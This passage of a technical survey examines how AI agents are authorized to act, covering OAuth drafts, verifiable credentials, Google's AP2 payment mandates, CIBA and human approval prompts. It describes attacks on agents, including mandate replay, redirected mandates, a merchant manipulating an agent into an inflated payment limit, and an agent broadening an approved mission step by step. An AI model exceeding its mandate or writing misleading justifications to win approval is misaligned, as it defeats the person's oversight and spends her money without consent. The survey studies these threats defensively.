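This could give employees more power than the administrator intended. If anyone in finance can create an agent in the `finance-ops` group, then any of them can give a new, untested program permission to correct expenses. The employer could restrict who assigns agents to groups, but that control would be in the agent platform, and the expense system has to trust what the platform reports about each agent.

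Carleton also allows the administrator to give permission to only one exact agent identifier. A person would again decide about each agent, but this would bring back the work the proposal is meant to remove. A reasonable compromise might be to let new agents read expenses automatically and require approval by name before an agent can change them.

None of the required fields in the grant names the person who created the agent. If the travel desk agent makes a bad correction, the expense system can identify the agent and the platform that vouched for it, but the employer has to find the responsible person in the platform's records. The agent could also keep running after its creator leaves the company. The platform can retire it by no longer signing new grants, but somebody has to notice that it should stop.

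Both versions of the draft cover only agents acting on their own behalf, meaning agents that use their own authority. Such an agent may still handle other people's data. The travel desk agent, for example, would be acting on its own behalf while changing the expenses of hundreds of employees. In July, Carleton raised the related problem of an agent that needs a user's data but can't reach the user. Several participants thought the OAuth group should address that problem.

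### Identity and permission

Flanagan objects that knowing which software made a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. The travel desk agent could have a genuine identifier, a valid credential and the right permissions, and still reclaim money from the wrong employee.

At the June meeting, AIMS had already argued that the group had to solve identity before it could reason about authorization. It treats the two as separate components, with authorization depending on identity. The expense system can't apply the travel desk agent's limits unless it can identify that agent as the caller, and it can't block one agent if it can't distinguish that agent from the others.

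Their argument is convincing for an employer's own agents, but identity may not always have to come first. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A hotel, for example, might only need proof that someone has authorized a booking up to a certain price.

The argument also doesn't answer Flanagan's objection that identity isn't enough. AIMS has firm rules for identifiers and credentials, and SPIFFE already provides working systems for them. An employer that followed AIMS in full would have good evidence of which agent changed an expense claim, but would have to write its own rules about which changes the agent may make.

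## Verifiable credentials and signed mandates

Verifiable credentials can prove an agent's authority to a hotel, even if the hotel doesn't know who sent the agent. A credential is a signed set of statements that its holder keeps and shows to others, and anyone who trusts the signer can check it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, finished version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials Data Model in May 2025.

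### Issuer, holder and verifier

Most identity systems share three roles, as Saavedra Martinez explains in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026). An issuer signs a credential, a holder keeps it and presents it, and a verifier checks it and decides what to do. Suppose the employer on the work trip has negotiated a cheaper rate with several hotels. It could issue the employee a credential with these contents, leaving out some technical fields and the signature:

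```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "CorporateTraveler"],
  "issuer": "did:web:employer.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-11-30T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:employee",
    "jobTitle": "Account manager",
    "corporateRate": true
  }
}
```

The employer's signature is the credential's proof and can be placed inside the credential or wrapped around it. A hotel looks up the employer's public key and checks the signature, the dates, and whether the employer has canceled the credential. The hotel can also ask the employee to sign a random value with her own key, so that someone who has only a stolen copy of the credential can't use it.

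The names beginning with `did:` are decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which W3C standardized separately. A DID leads to a document that lists its owner's public keys. For `did:web:employer.example`, that document is a file on the employer's website. No central registry has to issue DIDs, but verifiers still have to trust someone. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, point out that verifiers who use a public directory of DIDs place part of that trust in the directory, and that identifiers based on domain names depend on domain registrars.

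A credential works quite differently from an OAuth token:

| | OAuth access token | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | The client software | The holder, usually in a wallet |
| Who accepts it | Services that rely on the server that issued it | Any verifier that trusts the issuer |
| What it conveys | Permission to use a service | Statements that the verifier can act on |
| Typical lifetime | Minutes or hours | Months or years |

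The employee could show her credential to a hotel that her employer has never dealt with, and the employer wouldn't have to know. This suits agents that find new services as they work, but it also removes a chance for the employer to refuse the request.

Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal only part of a credential. In one common format, SD-JWT, the issuer signs a scrambled version (a salted hash) of each statement in the credential, and the holder reveals only the statements a verifier needs. The employee could prove that she qualifies for the corporate rate without giving her job title.

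### The person who opens the wallet

W3C's data model defines a holder as an entity that possesses credentials and produces presentations from them, so a holder doesn't have to be a person and can be an agent. The model leaves the method of sending presentations to other specifications, which is where human involvement appears. For example, OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a widely used protocol for showing credentials, describes a wallet that authenticates the user and gets their consent before responding to a verifier.

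The 2024 EU regulation that created the European digital identity wallet requires that people can present their data "under the sole control of the user". The European Commission's technical framework requires the wallet to get the user's approval each time before it presents data, and to let the user refuse. These designs assume that a person opens the wallet, sees who is requesting which data, and decides whether to share it.

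An agent that books a room overnight has no such person available. If the employee keeps the wallet key and the agent has to ask her to approve each presentation, she stays in control, but the agent has to wait until morning. If the agent holds the key, it can produce presentations that a hotel can't distinguish from hers. The signatures would still prove that the employer issued the credential and that someone used the right key, but not that she approved the presentation. A wallet that follows the EU rules shouldn't let the agent present the credential without her approval.

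The remaining option is to give the agent its own key and a credential stating what the user has authorized it to do. The user then decides once, in advance, about a range of actions. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that WE BUILD, a European wallet project, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, see wallets as a foundation for agents. They may have this arrangement in mind.

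### Delegation by credential

South, who later wrote the OpenID Foundation's white paper, made an early proposal of this kind with several colleagues in January 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It uses three tokens:

- a user token, in which an identity provider states who the employee is;
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits;
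- a delegation token, which links the other two, sets a scope and an expiry time, and carries the employee's signature.

The first two tokens can come from existing sign-in systems or take the form of verifiable credentials. The delegation token can carry evidence from the employee herself, which RFC 8693 lacks. The `act` claim in RFC 8693 records the authorization server's account of who is acting for whom.

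Saavedra Martinez extends the three roles with a fourth, the delegate, and keeps permission separate from credentials. A credential states who the employee is, while a signed "delegation grant" states what her agent may do. The verifier's decision takes five inputs:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C is the set of credentials, and π is the proof that the presenter controls the right keys. Δ is the chain of delegation grants from a trusted starting point to the agent. P is the verifier's policy, such as which issuers it trusts, and S is current information about what has been revoked. The answer is true only if the credentials and proofs are valid, each grant in the chain stays within the limits of the one before it, and the whole request satisfies the policy. The employee's decision affects the answer only through her signature on the first grant in Δ. The design can record grants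 on a blockchain but doesn't need one.

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon et al., 2025) describes a prototype in which each agent had its own decentralized identifier (DID), anchored on a shared ledger, and credentials from third parties. At the start of a conversation, two agents proved control of their DIDs and exchanged credentials. The exchange worked, but the researchers found limits when an agent's language model alone controlled the security steps.

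Subramanian and Sengupta, who work at Accenture Labs, take those steps away from the model. A separate wallet program holds the keys and signs on request, which keeps credentials out of the model's reach, as AIMS also requires. They illustrate the design with a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. The user signs a token that gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 and permission to delegate.
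2. The coordinator gives a flight agent a narrower token with a budget of $1,500. It lets the flight agent hold seats but not pay for them. Other agents get similar tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport.
3. The coordinator shows the user the complete plan with everything on hold.
4. If the user agrees, the coordinator revokes the holding tokens and issues new ones that allow the agents to spend exact amounts.
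5. Each airline or hotel checks the chain back to the user and refuses a token that goes beyond the one before it.

The user's second decision is well timed, because the prices are known and nothing has been paid. An airline can verify that decision if the user signs a new grant. If the user just tells the coordinator to go ahead, the airline has to rely on the coordinator, which is an agent that an attacker might manipulate.

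In practice, a hotel that doesn't know the employee's key can't tell whether a signature is hers. Subramanian and Sengupta accept that services such as banks would have to register their users' keys beforehand. Anyone can sign a delegation, so verifiers need an issuer they already trust to vouch for the signer. Banks and card networks already do something similar for payments.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

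Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most developed use of signed credentials to authorize agents. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's original roadmap limited the first version to purchases with the user present. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases without the user present. Google has handed further standardization to the FIDO Alliance.

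AP2 calls its signed authorizations mandates. They use the SD-JWT format rather than W3C's data model, but the roles of issuer, holder and verifier carry over. The first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two types, each with an open form for limits and a closed form for one exact purchase:

| Mandate | Who checks it | Open form | Closed form |
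|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | Acceptable merchants and items | One finished order |
| Payment | The card or wallet provider, the card network and the payment processor | Limits on amount, payee, payment method and date | One amount to one payee |

The user approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that MUST NOT depend on a language model. It could be a bank's app, a phone's wallet, or an ordinary part of the agent's own application. With the employee present, a hotel purchase runs like this:

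1. Her agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a description of the order.
2. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the hotel's signed order, which ties them together.
3. The trusted surface shows her the contents, authenticates her, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates if she consents.
4. Her card provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
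5. The hotel checks the checkout mandate against the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
6. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

This gives the employee a much more specific choice than an OAuth consent screen does, because she sees one hotel at one price. It also resembles ordinary online shopping, and according to the specification, a normal checkout page could often replace it.

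If she wants to leave before the agent finds a room, she approves open mandates instead. They contain her limits and the agent's public key, which stops other agents from using them. When the agent finds a room, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The hotel and the card provider receive both the open and closed mandates and MUST check that the purchase stays within her limits.

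### A hotel room for up to $200

Suppose the employee approves a room at one hotel for at most $200 and then boards a flight. Her open payment mandate might contain the following, with the agent's key and the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
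      "allowed": [{ "id": "hotel_1", "name": "Station Hotel" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLox..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "..." },
  "iat": 1796470200,
  "exp": 1796473800
}
```

The maximum is in cents, the last constraint ties the payment to her open checkout mandate, and the mandate lasts an hour. The agent finds a room for $199 and signs a closed mandate for 19,900 cents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the same limit, price and duration for a pair of limited-edition sneakers. Other attempts by the agent would end as follows:

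| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| $201 at the Station Hotel | Rejected, over the limit |
| $199 at another hotel | Rejected, wrong payee |
| $199 after two hours | Rejected, expired |
| $199 for a nonrefundable room | Accepted, unless the checkout mandate excludes that room's item number |
| $199 for a second room | Within the price limit, so a separate check has to catch it |

A price limit is easy to check because it is a number. In another example from AP2's documentation, someone asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. None of the constraints defined in version 0.2 can express "close to the main stage". The agent would have to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable ticket numbers, or the developer would have to define a new kind of constraint. The specification leaves the step from a request to a mandate out of scope, as AIMS does with missions.

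The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, but its own example has a maximum of 100.50. If one program read that figure as dollars and another as cents, the employee's limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Version 0.2 also leaves more of the limits to choice than the example suggests:

| Provision | Level |
|---|---|
| An open mandate names the agent's key | MUST |
| A verifier rejects a constraint it doesn't recognize | MUST |
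| An open mandate expires as soon as the task allows | RECOMMENDED |
| An open mandate contains any constraints | OPTIONAL |
| The card provider, network or processor rejects overlapping mandates | MAY |
| One shopping agent passes a mandate to another | Out of scope |

An open mandate with no spending limit therefore seems to conform. On the work trip, the current rules also wouldn't let the employee's agent pass her mandate to the travel company's agent.

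### What the signature proves

A valid mandate shows that its contents haven't changed since someone signed them. Who signed depends on the deployment. In AP2's "user credential" model, the employee holds a credential from an issuer that the hotel or card provider trusts, perhaps a bank, and her wallet signs the mandate with the matching key. In the "trusted agent provider" model, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key after obtaining her consent through its trusted surface.

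The second model is simpler because the employee needs no credential in advance, but the signature proves only that the agent's supplier vouches for her approval. The sample mandate for the sneakers, the documentation's main example, carries a key named `agent-provider-key-1`, so it has no signature from a user's own key. If she later disputes the purchase, the evidence that she approved it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. One company may also fill several or all of AP2's roles. If it ran the agent, the approval screen and the store of payment cards, few independent checks would remain.

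With either model, the signature can't show what appeared on the screen. The documentation includes a sample request to a wallet for the purchase of a pet rabbit. In it, the agent prepares one object with the text to display, including a price of $150, and another with the mandates to sign. A wallet that displayed the text without checking it against the mandates could get a genuine approval for the wrong purchase. Much of the employee's protection therefore depends on how well the trusted surface is built.

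The work trip also doesn't fit AP2's glossary, which defines the user as the human who starts the task and provides the financial authority. Here the employee starts the task and her employer provides the authority. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature after the authority of the person behind it has changed. They work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products. They propose that a company keep a current record of who may spend how much, and that the payment system check it just before paying. If the employee changed jobs during her flight, her mandate alone would still look valid, but that check could stop the booking.

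Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published for comment a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework is meant to give those companies access to this information.

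### Reused mandates and manipulated agents

Researchers found two weaknesses in how early AP2 mandates might work in practice. One is replay, in which a valid mandate is used more than once. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when an agent retries a payment after a slow response. The other is context-binding failure, in which a valid mandate is applied to a different task or merchant from the one the user intended.

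Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, concluded that the protocol's text did not require verifiers to prevent either. The researchers, who work at eBay, proposed a checkpoint between the agent and the merchant. It gives each mandate a number that works only once, and it compares a signed hash with one that it calculates from the actual request:

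H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

If the agent sends the mandate to a different merchant, the two hashes don't match and the checkpoint refuses the payment. In simulations, enforcing single use alone stopped replays within the same task but not redirected mandates, while checking the hash alone stopped redirected mandates but not those replays. Together, the two checks stopped every attack. A comparison system with neither check inevitably stopped none, so the timing result is more useful. At 10,000 requests per second, checking a mandate took about 3.7 milliseconds, including about 1.2 for the two additional checks.

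AP2 version 0.2 includes replay defenses, and its closed mandates refer to one merchant's signed order. To prevent duplicate purchases, the agent MUST NOT reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Card providers, networks and processors MAY reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. AP2's security guidance treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it seems odd to require the check on the agent's side and leave the independent one optional. Under the guidance, ordinary code should control the signing key instead of the language model, which helps against the model's mistakes but not against a dishonest supplier.

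Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoint can't stop an agent that someone has manipulated into getting a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in version 0.2 of the protocol. They listed 48 threats and, assuming no defenses beyond the protocol's own, rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they had built.

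In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant led the agent to prepare a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone, and the approval screen described the extra $30 as room for checkout costs. The user approved it, and the merchant charged $80. Every signature was valid and the payment stayed within the signed limit. Aviv and colleagues conclude that signatures alone don't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

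Several of their repairs apply to the agent's own software. The agent could use a merchant's text to learn about a fee but never to justify a higher limit, and fixed rules outside the language model would flag any mandate that goes beyond the user's request. Other repairs apply to the approval screen, which should show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, refuse a maximum above the user's own limit, and sign only what it has displayed. These rules are sensible, but the screen can enforce the user's limit only if it gets that limit from somewhere other than the agent. The employee could type "$200" into the trusted surface herself, though this would be less convenient.

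In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, calls for cryptographically verifiable human authorization and limits. AP2 can already provide much of the cryptography. The camera example suggests that FIDO's groups will also have to specify what people see before they approve.

### W3C's work on agents

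The credentials data model and DIDs are both W3C Recommendations, the status W3C gives its finished standards. Its work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage, with the AI Agent Protocol Community Group still drafting a way for agents to identify each other. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a process in which agents use DID documents for a first handshake and then exchange tasks and capabilities. The handshake would help the employee's agent confirm that it has reached the travel company's real agent, but it wouldn't establish what the employee has authorized.

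The Web Machine Learning Community Group has worked on WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A hotel's page could offer a "search rooms" tool, for example, so the agent doesn't have to work out where to click. The proposal's early explainer described people browsing alongside an agent and excluded fully autonomous use from its goals. WebMCP is the most explicit of the W3C groups' agent designs in assuming that a person is watching.

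A W3C community group's report is not a W3C standard, and it isn't on track to become one unless a working group takes it up. One W3C working group is developing the Digital Credentials API, which lets a website request a credential from the user's wallet. The API isn't specific to agents, but AP2 recommends using it, where available, to get a user's approval of a mandate.

The boundary between W3C and the IETF is also easy to misread. An individual draft at the IETF defines a type of DID for agents and asks W3C to register it. One of the draft's principles is that every agent action must trace to a human or an authorized organization. Registration would make the new DID type easier to find, but it would not make the draft or that principle a W3C standard. Still, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two organizations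 than one might expect.

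## Asking a person during the task

A signed mandate or an administrator's policy sets in advance what an agent may do. On the work trip, the employer might instead want the employee to confirm any hotel over $200 just before the agent books it, when she can see the price and the alternatives. Several standards let a service or an authorization server pause the agent and get a decision from a person. They differ in who can trigger the question, who writes it, and what evidence of the answer remains.

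### Step-up, a second device and an exact amount

The oldest method in OAuth is to make the user sign in again. Under a 2023 IETF standard called step-up authentication, a service can refuse a valid token because the sign-in behind it was too weak or too long ago. A shop might do this when a purchase exceeds a threshold, which it can calculate using rules the authorization server doesn't have access to. In IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), the last draft before the standard, the service specifies how strong or recent the sign-in must be, the client sends the user's browser back to the authorization server, and the user signs in again.

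This brings the employee back, but mainly to confirm her identity, and she may learn nothing about the hotel. MCP's version of step-up, in which a client returns to request a missing scope, does ask her to approve that scope, but a scope such as `travel.pay` doesn't include a price. Both methods also require her to be at a browser.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) removes the browser. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device on which someone uses a service from the device on which she signs in and consents, which can be far away. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a version for banks, gives the example of a customer authorizing a payment at a shop or fuel station terminal. An agent on a distant server is much like the terminal, because it can't show the employee a sign-in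 page either.

CIBA sets out how to reach her. To state what she is approving, a client can add a rich authorization request, which the IETF standardized in 2023 as RFC 9396. It uses the `authorization_details` field that an ID-JAG can also carry. For a $240 room, the field might contain:

```json
[{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://pay.employer.example"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "240.00" },
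  "creditorName": "Station Hotel"
}]
```

Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* and cidaas' *Initiate CIBA Authentication*, both written for developers, describe the messages. With the payment details added, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent's application contacts the employer's authorization server directly. It proves its own identity, says which user it needs, and sends the payment details.
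2. The server creates a request and immediately returns an identifier for it, called `auth_req_id`.
3. The server sends a notification to the employee's phone.
4. She opens the app, signs in, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses the payment.
5. Meanwhile, the application keeps asking the server for a token, quoting the identifier.
6. If she has approved, the server issues an access token, and the agent uses it to pay the hotel through the employer's payment service.

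The agent never handles her password or draws the approval screen. If it requested approval for $240 and then tried to pay $300, a payment service that enforces the details would refuse the payment. But the agent's application supplies those details, and the example has no field for "nonrefundable", so she could approve an accurate price without learning that she can't get a refund.

CIBA also doesn't guarantee that the user makes a decision about the purchase. Curity notes that the user consents "if required", so a deployment could use the procedure only to confirm her identity. And because a client starts the process, a malicious one could send her prompts she didn't expect. To guard against this, CIBA lets a server require a code known only to the user before it prompts her.

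### A click in the agent's own interface

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own interface, as MCP recommends for tool calls. Kasselman and colleagues write in their draft on the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A payment service, for example, can't see a click in another application, so it would have to rely on a report from the same software that is requesting the payment.

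The authorization server therefore makes the final decision. The July 2026 version of the draft divides the work as follows:

| Provision | Level |
|---|---|
| The authorization server concludes that a request needs the user's explicit confirmation | MAY |
| In that case, it declines the request or gets further authorization from the user | SHOULD |
| A confirmation in the agent's interface is bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server | MUST |
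| The agent turns the confirmation into an OAuth authorization event before it uses a protected service | SHOULD |
| The agent treats a click in its own interface as sufficient authorization | MUST NOT |
| The agent uses CIBA to reach the user | Offered as an option |

The two firm rules cover what counts as approval after somebody has clicked. No rule requires an authorization server to ask, so one that never asks can conform. Even when a server has concluded that it needs the user's confirmation, waiting for it is recommended (SHOULD) but not required.

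The MUST NOT may also change less than it appears to. If the agent already holds a token that covers hotel payments, it has a verifiable grant, and the payment service will accept the payment whether or not the employee clicked anything. Her approval then proves nothing to anyone outside the application, but she can still refuse, and an application that respects her refusal will stop the payment without help from any server.

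Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task, because only the client can start it. To use it for a payment, an agent would have to determine that the payment needs approval before contacting the payment service. Often it can't, because only the service has the rules about amounts and payees. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, lists this among the few areas where combining existing standards isn't enough and new work is needed.

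### Letting the service write the question

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal by McGuinness and three of the AIMS authors, has the service start the approval process. The agent tries to pay for the room with the token it has. The payment service refuses and returns a signed challenge that describes the payment and gives a reason for needing approval. The agent passes the challenge to the client, here the application the employee uses, and the client presents it to an authorization server. That server finds the right person, gets the approval, and issues a token tied to this one transaction, which the agent uses to retry the payment.

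The agent MUST relay the challenge unchanged and MUST NOT substitute its own description. The client has to take the payment details it displays from the validated challenge or the service's own records, and it MUST treat anything the agent adds as advisory. These rules would have helped in the camera example from Aviv and colleagues, where a merchant misled the agent, which then prepared both the mandate and the explanation of the extra $30.

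The service can tell a person what action it is about to take, but not why the agent requested it. In the draft's example, a request to approve a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd gives the reason "Approval is required before initiating this payment." The person reading it learns the amount and the payee, but not whether the payment makes sense. To judge that, they would need the agent's explanation, which they can't fully trust.

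Rosomakho and colleagues also let someone other than the user approve. If a hotel exceeds the travel budget, the authorization server could ask the employee's manager, which CIBA's usual pattern of one user with two devices doesn't readily cover. The approving party can also be a "policy decision point", software that applies rules. A token issued under this mechanism therefore shows that some authority approved the payment, but that authority may not have been a person.

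The service may send a challenge only if the agent has announced that it supports challenges, or if the service knows this some other way. When an older agent without this support asks to pay $240, the service has to refuse or let the payment through. A manager may also take a day to answer, and an authorization server today has to return an error in the meantime, according to IETF's *DTR* (2026), a draft for "deferred token responses". The draft would let the server accept the request and answer later.

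Other IETF drafts address the same gap. In *Agent Native Authorization* (April 2026), the agent pauses before a sensitive operation and gets a token as proof of the user's approval. *User-Mediated Credential Delivery* (July 2026), which cites the AIMS section, moves the decision out of the agent's environment into one the user trusts. This second draft describes its methods as patent pending, which may discourage others from adopting them.

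### Who writes the words on the screen

Four individual drafts give more detail on what a person is asked or what record remains. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) preserves evidence of the approval, and *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) marks the actions that need approval. The other two, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) and *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), are unrelated designs that share a name.

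| Draft | What the person sees | Who wrote the words | What is signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A sentence describing the operation | The authorization server, working from a policy the agent wrote | The sentence, the click and the time |
| Cruz | Not specified | Not specified | The list of actions that need approval |
| Hardt | The service's description and the agent's justification, kept visibly apart | The service and the agent, each for its own part | Tokens that can carry a hash of the approved mission |
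| Rosenberg and White | A reason and a description of each scope | The agent and the service | An access token, with no record of the text specified |

In the design by Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Cisco, the agent turns an instruction such as "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night" into a rule that software can enforce, and sends the rule to the authorization server. The server shows the user a plain sentence about adding items under $50 to the cart until 23:59 that day. When the user clicks, the server signs a record of the sentence, the click, the time and the session, and puts the record in the access token. This design captures what the user read more directly than the other three.

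The sample also shows that a rule can allow more than the user agreed to. Its rule permits any transaction up to $50. The token's expiry enforces the 23:59 deadline, but nothing in the rule limits the agent to filling a cart. If the shop relied on that rule alone, the agent could buy something, and the evidence would prove that the user had agreed to something narrower. That might help her in a dispute, but it wouldn't prevent the purchase. Whether the rule matches what she agreed to depends on how the server translates it into the sentence, which the draft doesn't define.

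The user's original instruction is also easy to lose. Liu and colleagues want an audit to show what the user first said, so that someone can later tell an ambiguous request from a bad interpretation. But in their draft, the agent's proposal leaves out the user's words, and including a reference to them, such as a hash, is optional (MAY). If the agent interpreted "cheap" as "$50", an investigator with only the token would see just the "$50". The draft was due to expire in September 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a newer Alibaba draft from July, also includes consent evidence.

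Cruz puts the approval requirement in the agent's token. An `oversight` claim might list `execute.payment` and `cms.publish` (publishing an article). A service that receives a request for a listed action MUST NOT complete it automatically. The authorization server signs the list, so the agent can't remove an entry. This makes the profile stricter than AIMS, where asking a person is optional throughout.

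Cruz's draft does not specify how a person then approves the action. The service returns an error and should include a link for requesting approval, but the person who opens it could see a full description of the payment or just a button. Services also compare action names exactly, so an oversight list containing `execute.payment` has no effect on a payment that a service calls `booking.pay`. Reece wanted conditions like these to survive every handover between agents. Cruz requires a delegated token to have less power than its parent, through fewer capabilities, tighter constraints, a shorter life or less room for further delegation, but that rule does not require the oversight list to be carried over or tightened. Cruz's draft had an expiry date in August 2026.

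The draft by Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth framework, gives each person a "person server" that handles requests from her agents. Hardt writes of an agent's explanations that "the agent chooses the words and gains from being believed," so the person server MUST visibly separate the agent's words from the service's and attribute them to the agent. It also MUST NOT base a decision only on the agent's text when the service has described the same operation.

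The person can also question the agent. In Hardt's example, the person asks, "Why do you need write access to my calendar?" The agent can explain that it has to send a meeting invitation, reduce its request to read-only access, or withdraw it. The server must cap the number of rounds, and Hardt recommends five. Letting the person ask questions addresses the complaint by Chen and colleagues that users can only grant or deny a request. But the answers still come from the agent, and getting a wrong answer that is persuasive may be worse than getting no answer.

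For longer work, Hardt offers optional missions. The agent describes the task it proposes in ordinary language, such as planning a trip to Japan for about $5,000 and preparing an itinerary before booking anything. The person or her server can edit the description before approving it. In the sample, the agent requests tools for searching, booking flights and booking hotels, but the approved mission lists only tools for searching and reading. The tokens include a hash of the approved text, so nobody can later attach a different text to them undetected.

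The hash fixes the wording but doesn't enforce it. Hardt writes that nothing in the protocol enforces the list of approved tools, and the list of approved services isn't a limit either. The person server has to judge whether each new request fits the mission, and it MAY accept some changes to the work without asking her. Hardt also describes how an agent could get approval for a modest mission and broaden it in small steps until it includes work she would have refused at the start. The server SHOULD show her the accumulated changes each time. The approver can also be a "supervision server" instead of a person.

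Rosenberg and White designed their AAuth for customers who reach a company's AI agent by telephone or text message, where the agent can't show a consent screen. The agent collects personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number, and the authorization server issues a token if the combination matches a customer. This is meant to stop a language model from acting for the wrong person by inventing a detail, because an invented combination will rarely match anyone. It offers less protection against a caller who has stolen the real details.

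For riskier actions, such as a transfer of funds, the AI agent needs approval from a "live agent", a member of the company's support staff. That person sees a reason written by the AI agent, which the server MUST repeat word for word, along with descriptions of the scopes published by the service. In the first version, *AAuth* (White, 2025), the end user gave approval on a similar screen. The later design gives the decision to an employee who may never have heard the call and must rely mostly on the AI agent's reason. Unlike Hardt's rules, these don't tell the server to label that reason as the AI agent's own. Rosenberg and White's draft expired in April 2026 with parts of the token request unfinished.

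### Whether people judge what they approve

All of these designs assume that people will think about the questions they are asked. South predicted that people would approve requests reflexively but gave no measurements. Researchers have, however, studied older prompts for years.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that listed an app's permissions before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. OAuth consent screens are fairly similar, since they also show users a list of technical labels before giving them something they already want.

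People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers on more than 25 million security warnings. They measured how often users continued past each kind:

| Warning | Share of users' encounters in which they continued |
|---|---|
| Malware and phishing, Firefox | About a tenth |
| Malware and phishing, Chrome | About a quarter |
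| Problem with a site's encryption certificate, Firefox | About a third |
| Problem with a site's encryption certificate, Chrome | 70.2% |

The gap between the two browsers on certificate warnings suggests that design matters a great deal, although the browsers' users may also have differed. Approving an agent's requests is much more likely to become habitual than clicking through malware warnings, because the requests are frequent and usually harmless, while malware warnings are rare and mean roughly the same thing each time.

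The closest evidence on agents comes from programmers. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them, though people often treat it as proof. If 7 requests in 100 were bad, a careful user who refused exactly those would approve 93%, and so would someone who refused 7 at random. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to insert known bad requests into ordinary work and count how many of them users approved.

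Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of the coding agent let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible way to supervise code, which a programmer can usually inspect and undo. It would suit the employee less well, because she isn't watching the agent book her hotel and can't undo a nonrefundable payment.

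### Asking less often

If attention is scarce, one option is to ask for approval only when it matters. South's paper recommends basing approval requirements on risk, and step-up authentication, Cruz's list and the transaction challenge could all support this. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to a restricted environment cut prompts by 84% in internal use, since the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't do damage outside it.

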